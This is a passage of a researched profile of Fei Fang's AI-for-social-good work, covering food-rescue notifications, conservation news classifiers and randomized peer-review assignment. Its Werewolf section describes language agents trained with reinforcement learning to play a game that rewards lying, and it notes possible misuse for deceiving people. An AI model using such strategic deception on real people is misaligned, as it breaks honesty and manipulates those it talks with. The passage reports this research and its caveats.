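These rules treated all nearby volunteers alike. In *A Recommender System for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms*, Shi, Lizarondo and Fang (2021) developed a way to choose which volunteers to notify about each delivery. Fang (2024) describes the method and its results in *AI for Food Rescue*, a lecture for her students. The first wave of notifications had reached 964 people on average, but included the person who eventually claimed the delivery only 43.9 percent of the time. On historical data, choosing the 964 people whom a neural network rated most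 likely to claim each delivery raised that figure to 72.7 percent.

The system kept picking the same people. A group of 446 volunteers, including 39 of the 50 most active, received notifications almost all the time. Fang feared that they would get annoyed and delete the app, and that the service would lose the volunteers it most depended on. The researchers therefore limited each volunteer to six notifications a day. Under this limit, notifying a volunteer in the morning may prevent the program from notifying them about a better-suited delivery in the afternoon. The program therefore plans ahead by assuming that the rest of the day will resemble the same weekday in each of the previous three weeks. With the limit, it still included the right volunteer 64.5 percent of the time.

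### Results with real volunteers

412 Food Rescue adopted new notification rules in February 2020. Over the next three weeks, volunteers claimed 88 percent of deliveries, up from 84 percent before, and the average time to a claim fell from 78 minutes to 43. The app also sent about a fifth fewer notifications. After 1 March, as the pandemic began, the share claimed rose to 92 percent. Fang calls the comparison preliminary and warns that many other factors may have affected it. The three-week period is also short, and her figures don't include the dispatcher's interventions, which the rules were meant to reduce.

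In May and June 2022, the researchers gave the recommender a much better test, a randomized trial covering all food donations in the Pittsburgh area. The trial compared the recommender, and a version of it that made some random choices to learn about other volunteers, with the old practice of notifying nearby volunteers.

| | Nearby volunteers | Recommender | Recommender with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
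| First wave included the person who claimed | 46.8% | 65.1% | 48.9% |
| Deliveries claimed, all areas | 80.7% | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| Deliveries claimed, downtown | 89.7% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Deliveries claimed, outer suburbs | 45.7% | 68.8% | 57.5% |

The recommender cut the share of unclaimed deliveries from 19.3 to 11.8 percent. This is the outcome that matters because notifying the right person is of little use if she would have found the delivery anyway. The evidence for the reduction is moderate because the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the trial tested two versions of the system, which made a good result by chance more likely. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, the refereed account of the project, also reports a significant improvement.

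Most of the benefit seems to have come from the outer suburbs, where volunteers are scarce. The difference there was large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Downtown, volunteers claimed slightly fewer deliveries with the recommender, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Fang reports that the model's performance declined over time, so it needs regular retraining.

In the 2022 trial, the gap between downtown and the outer suburbs was 44 percentage points under the old method, based on distance, and 18 with the recommender, so the old method served the suburbs worse. An algorithm could still widen the gap elsewhere or over a longer period, and *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), which Fang coauthored, warns that such algorithms can cause severe geographical disparities. Its method lets the number of notifications vary with the circumstances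 of a delivery.

### Food rescue since the trial

Later research looked more closely at the volunteers' experience. In *Predicting and Presenting Task Difficulty for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms*, Shi, Zhi and colleagues studied how to warn volunteers that a delivery may be hard. Volunteers found the predictions helpful but wanted to know the reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4 write explanations based on the factors that most influenced each prediction. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) accounts for volunteers gaining or losing interest, and looks for ways to notify them that get today's food delivered and keep them engaged. Its tests used a model built from a food-rescue organization's data.

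The newest tool in use deals with complaints. 412 Food Rescue receives more than 1,800 comments a year from volunteers about problems such as closed food pantries and wrong directions. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of a 2026 AI conference, describes a system that sorts these comments into seven categories with a language model, ranks donors and recipients by how often volunteers have trouble with them, and suggests corrections to the directions. The nonprofit launched the system in May 2025.

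On 125 comments the researchers had labeled by hand, RescueLens caught 97 percent of those reporting a problem, and 83 percent of the comments it flagged did report one. (The paper's abstract gives 96 and 71 percent.) The researchers preferred false alarms, which staff can discard, to missed complaints. They chose a small OpenAI model that costs about $15 a year to run over a slightly more accurate one that costs $250.

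The ranking may be the most useful part. Five donors, who accounted for 2.5 percent of trips, caused at least a quarter of the complaints in each of four categories, so the staff can address many problems by contacting a few shops. The donor relations coordinator said that she looked at RescueLens every day and that about half of the comments it reported called for action. But Raman and colleagues did not measure whether volunteers ran into fewer problems afterwards or were more likely to keep volunteering.

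## Awards, recent research and public views on AI, 2021 to 2026

### Honors and promotion

Fang won her major honors, most of them for early-career researchers, between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* named her to "AI's 10 to Watch", its list of promising young researchers, according to Aspen Digital. The next year she won the Computers and Thought Award, which IJCAI, the organization behind the conference of that name, gives to outstanding young scientists in AI. Earlier winners include Andrew Ng, Daphne Koller and Peter Stone, her coauthor on green security games. Two Carnegie Mellon alumni founded the prize with royalties from a 1963 book of the same name, according to Aupperlee's *Fang, Sandholm Honored for Significant Contributions to AI* (2021). IJCAI chose Fang for combining machine learning with game theory and applying the results to security, the environment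 and food insecurity, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2021 award winners* (2021).

Also in 2021, Fang received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation. Aupperlee (2021), in *Fang, Pfenning Receive NSF Career Awards*, calls it the foundation's most prestigious award for young faculty. Fang and a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon received nearly $1 million between them.

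Fang was one of 118 researchers to receive a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2022. The fellowship pays $75,000 over two years and recognizes past work and future promise. Jim Herbsleb, who nominated her, praised her "rare combination of significant theoretical advances and high-impact practical applications", according to Aupperlee and Duffy. In 2023 she won the Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence, which Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gives to its current and former researchers. Newell was an AI pioneer who believed that "good science responds to real phenomena or real problems", according to UMIACS's *Dhulipala Honored with Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence* (2023).

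Fang was an assistant professor in February 2022. She had been promoted to associate professor by the 2024 AAAI conference on AI, according to the *Invited Speakers* page of a workshop there. Her department is now called the Software and Societal Systems Department.

### Language models that play Werewolf

Language models have become a large part of Fang's research since about 2023. They can discuss a game fluently but tend to play predictably. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. In every game, the model's written reasoning reached the right answer, which is to pick one of the three moves at random with equal probability (a mixed strategy, in the language of security games). But its actual choices clearly favored Rock, so an opponent could exploit it by always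 playing Paper.

Fang and her coauthors, who were all at Tsinghua, used Werewolf, a party game about lying, to look for a remedy. In their version, two of the seven players are secretly werewolves and know each other. The other five, a seer, a doctor and three ordinary villagers, know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the seer finds out whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor picks one person to save. During the day the survivors talk, often dishonestly, and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

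The usual way to train a game-playing program is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a win. This normally requires a fixed list of moves, and nobody can list everything a player might say when arguing about who is a werewolf.

Xu and colleagues therefore divide the work between two programs. The language model sorts what the players have said into likely truths and likely lies, predicts each player's role, and proposes several different things to say or do. A smaller neural network then gives each proposal a probability, and the agent uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Reinforcement learning trains only the smaller network, through games against itself, its earlier versions, and language-model players with set styles.

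The training improved the agent's choices. On the first night, the doctor knows nothing about the other players, so her best move is to save herself. A language model without the training saved someone else 38 percent of the time, while the trained agent saved itself 94 percent of the time. The werewolves should choose their first victim at random so that the doctor can't guess whom to save. The untrained model favored one player, while the trained agent spread its choices almost evenly.

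In a tournament with 100 games for each pairing, the agent did better than four other language-model agents, both as the villagers and as the werewolves. The researchers also recruited 160 people. They filled one seat at the table with a person, the trained agent or the plain language model, and compared how often each won:

| Who filled the seat | Win rate with six people | Win rate with six trained agents |
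|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 42% | 42% |
| Trained agent | 52% | 50% |
| Person | 52% | 48% |

Xu and colleagues call this human-level performance, but it is the level of the average recruit, and the comparison would be less favorable against experts if they win more often. Each figure is an average over 100 games, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The ten-point advantage over the plain model could also be due to chance in a single comparison, but it is more convincing because a similar gap appeared in both settings and the tournament results agree with it.

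In another test, the language model had to choose among its own proposals, and its win rate fell from 30 to 23 percent as a villager and from 70 to 61 percent as a werewolf. That was about as bad as proposing only one move, so having several good options didn't help much while the model's own biases still determined its choice.

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), Xu, Gu and colleagues continued this research without Fang. They argue that existing agents still explore too little of what a player could say.

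Fang also coauthored *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), which uses a language model to simulate patients so that trainee therapists can practice. It gives the model a profile, based on cognitive behavioral therapy, of a patient's beliefs and habits of thought, which the trainee tries to identify through conversation.

### Finding conservation news

The conservation organization WWF wants to learn about new roads, railways and pipelines near protected areas while it can still influence the plans. Its staff used to search for such news by hand. *NewsPanda* (Keh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that Fang's group built with WWF to automate the search.

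Each week, NewsPanda searches for articles that mention any of 1,074 conservation sites in India and Nepal. A classifier then flags articles about threats to conservation and articles about infrastructure. It is built on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, and also uses each article's topic and tone. A cheerful article about a forest, for example, is more likely to be about tourism than a threat.

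Training the classifier required articles labeled by experts, but WWF's experts had little time. The researchers therefore had them label the 300 articles that an early version of the classifier had classified with the least confidence. They measured the benefit with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant articles that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1. Adding the 300 uncertain articles to the training data raised the score from 0.59 to 0.67, while adding 300 random ones raised it only to 0.64.

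The experts also disagreed on more than a tenth of the articles, so the researchers added a training method that tolerates wrong labels. In laboratory tests, the finished tool scored 0.74 on conservation and 0.85 on infrastructure. RoBERTa without the additions scored 0.72 and 0.80, so most of the performance came from the existing language model. A method that only counted keywords scored 0.42 and 0.32.

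WWF has used NewsPanda since February 2022. From March to July 2022, three WWF teams checked its results. The UK team labeled articles from all locations, and the other two labeled those from their own countries.

| Team | Conservation: precision | Conservation: recall | Infrastructure: precision | Infrastructure: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 85% | 61% | 46% | 25% |
| Nepal | 90% | 92% | 92% | 31% |
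| UK | 88% | 82% | 100% | 46% |

NewsPanda performed well on conservation articles but missed more than half of the infrastructure articles, the ones WWF could do most about. Keh and colleagues explain that most of the mistakes in India came from two to four stories that outlets had rewritten into 20 to 40 articles, so one misjudged story counted many times. That doesn't account for the low recall outside India. They had favored precision because they thought staff would stop trusting a tool that sent them irrelevant articles. In a separate check, NewsPanda identified 62 percent of the articles in news digests that WWF Nepal had compiled by hand.

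Even so, Keh and colleagues estimated that NewsPanda saved over 30 hours of work a week. One WWF employee said that two interns had spent two or three days a week on the search and found seven to ten articles, while NewsPanda supplied more than 50. The tool also groups articles about the same site when every pair shares at least three keywords, which helps staff follow a project over several months.

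In August 2022 NewsPanda flagged a planned road in India that would take 5.9 hectares of forest land. WWF found that the project was at an early enough stage for WWF to join the discussions. This is evidence that the tool gives early warning, but Keh and colleagues don't report whether WWF changed the plans, so the benefit to the forest is unknown.

NewsPanda read only English, while many local projects appear first, or only, in local languages. Jain, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *Where It Really Matters*, address this with NewsSerow, which needs just ten labeled articles in a new language. It uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

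1. The model summarizes the article in three sentences, in the original language.
2. It reads the titles and summaries of the ten labeled examples, with explanations of their labels, and decides whether the new article is relevant.
3. If it decides that the article is relevant, it reviews its own decision and can reverse it.

Jain and colleagues added the third step because the model often classified articles as relevant to conservation when they had hardly any connection to it. For example, it tended to flag any article that mentioned a protected area. They tested NewsSerow on 276 articles in Nepali and 125 in Spanish from Colombia, and compared it with simpler uses of the same model and with XLM-R, a multilingual model that they trained on more than 1,700 labeled articles.

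| Method | Nepali: precision | Nepali: recall | Nepali: F1 | Spanish: precision | Spanish: recall | Spanish: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 79% | 32% | 0.46 | 100% | 14% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples | 68% | 58% | 0.62 | 39% | 100% | 0.56 |
| NewsSerow | 88% | 58% | 0.70 | 89% | 71% | 0.79 |
| XLM-R | 70% | 71% | 0.70 | 69% | 95% | 0.80 |

NewsSerow roughly matched the F1 scores of XLM-R with far fewer examples. But XLM-R's training set contained only 172 articles in Nepali and 73 in Spanish, with the rest in English, so a model trained on many articles in the local language might do better than either. NewsSerow also missed 42 percent of the relevant Nepali articles, compared with 29 percent for XLM-R. That difference matters to WWF because, if the aim is to hear about a road before construction starts, missing a relevant article may be worse than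 reading a few irrelevant ones.

WWF's offices in Nepal and Colombia have adopted NewsSerow. Jain and colleagues write that it has greatly reduced the work in Nepal.

### Cheating in peer review

Fang has also applied randomization to the way computer science conferences assign papers to reviewers. These conferences assign many papers at once, and often ask reviewers to bid for the papers they would like. A program combines the bids with other information, such as the reviewers' past publications, into a *similarity* score for each pair of reviewer and paper. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity, within limits on how many papers each person reviews.

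A reviewer who wants a friend's paper can therefore bid high on it and low on everything else. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a computing community where investigators found reviewers and authors bidding for each other's papers this way. A reviewer can also use this method to get a rival's paper and try to have it rejected, and two or three reviewers doing so could keep a whole line of research from being published.

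Jecmen and colleagues propose randomizing the assignment of papers, much as a guard with a predictable routine would randomize patrols. They cap the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper, which limits manipulation without requiring anyone to identify the cheats or guess their motives. If the cap is 50 percent, even a reviewer who games the bids perfectly will fail to get the paper they want at least half the time.

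Let S be the similarity between a reviewer and a paper, F the probability that the reviewer gets the paper, and Q the cap. A linear program chooses the probabilities that maximize

Σ S × F, with every F no greater than its Q,

where the sum runs over all pairs of reviewers and papers. The probabilities for each paper must add up to the number of reviews it needs, and those for each reviewer can't exceed the number of papers she has agreed to take. The organizers can set a lower cap for pairs they find suspicious, such as a reviewer and an author who have worked together.

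The program must then turn these probabilities into an assignment. Drawing each pair separately could leave some papers with no reviewers. Suppose reviewers A and B must each take one of papers 1 and 2, and all four pairs have a probability of one half. If the algorithm raises the probability of A getting paper 1, it must lower that of A getting paper 2, raise that of B getting paper 2 and lower that of B getting paper 1 to keep the totals for each reviewer and paper the same. It makes this circular change until at least one probability reaches 0 or 1, then looks for another circle among the undecided pairs. It chooses the direction of each change at random, with odds that preserve every pair's original probability overall.

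This step always works, unlike in security games, because any probabilities that respect the limits on reviewers and papers can be produced by a lottery over complete assignments.

The drawback is that some papers go to less suitable reviewers. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With a 50 percent cap, it kept 90.8 percent of the highest possible total similarity. That loss seems small, but similarity is only a stand-in for review quality, which the test didn't measure.

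The cap is also weaker against groups. If three friends of an author all bid for her paper, each could have a 50 percent chance of getting it, so an average of one and a half of them would review it. Two dishonest reviewers out of three can outvote the honest one. Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general, but they give an efficient method for a useful special case, in which the organizers divide reviewers into groups, for instance by university, and the program never assigns two people from the same group to one paper. On the ICLR data, this extra rule barely reduced the quality of the assignments, but it can't stop a ring whose members come from different groups.

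Randomization also helps keep reviewers anonymous. If a conference publishes its similarity scores and uses a predictable, public algorithm, anyone can rerun the algorithm to find out who reviewed each paper. With capped probabilities, an author could learn only that a certain person had at most, say, an even chance of being the reviewer.

Fang's later papers on the problem include a comparison of ways to prevent manipulation (2022) and a dataset of malicious bids (2023), both listed by ExpertFile.

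### What Fang has said about AI

Fang's public remarks are mostly about what AI can do for society. According to ExpertFile, a 2018 *MIT Technology Review* profile of her opened with the words "Fei Fang has saved lives". That claim goes further than her own remarks, and the evidence on her ferry patrols can't support it.

Her papers with nonprofits are more cautious about what AI can achieve by itself. Keh and colleagues, including Fang, write that NewsPanda's maps and its tools for organizing articles each took at least as much engineering as the classifier and were essential to winning over WWF's staff. They urge other researchers to pay more attention to such components. Fang has taught a course at Carnegie Mellon for a wider audience, "Demystifying AI for Everyone".

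Fang coauthored a study in which a robot insulted people while they played a game against it. The insults hurt, even though they came from a machine. In 2019, she described the experiment as one of the first on people and robots that aren't cooperating. She expected home assistants to be cooperative, but saw a possible risk in settings such as online shopping, where she said "they may not have the same goals as we do".

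This concern is greater for the Werewolf research, because the agent learned to play a game that rewards lying. Xu and colleagues, again including Fang, acknowledge that their method could be misused to deceive people. They told participants in advance that the AI players might be dishonest. They say their software works only in a text version of Werewolf, but this is limited reassurance because someone could apply the same method to other kinds of conversation. They also say that an agent good at spotting lies could help people recognize manipulation. This is plausible, but they tested the agent's ability to detect lies only within the game.

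None of these remarks addresses catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate it.
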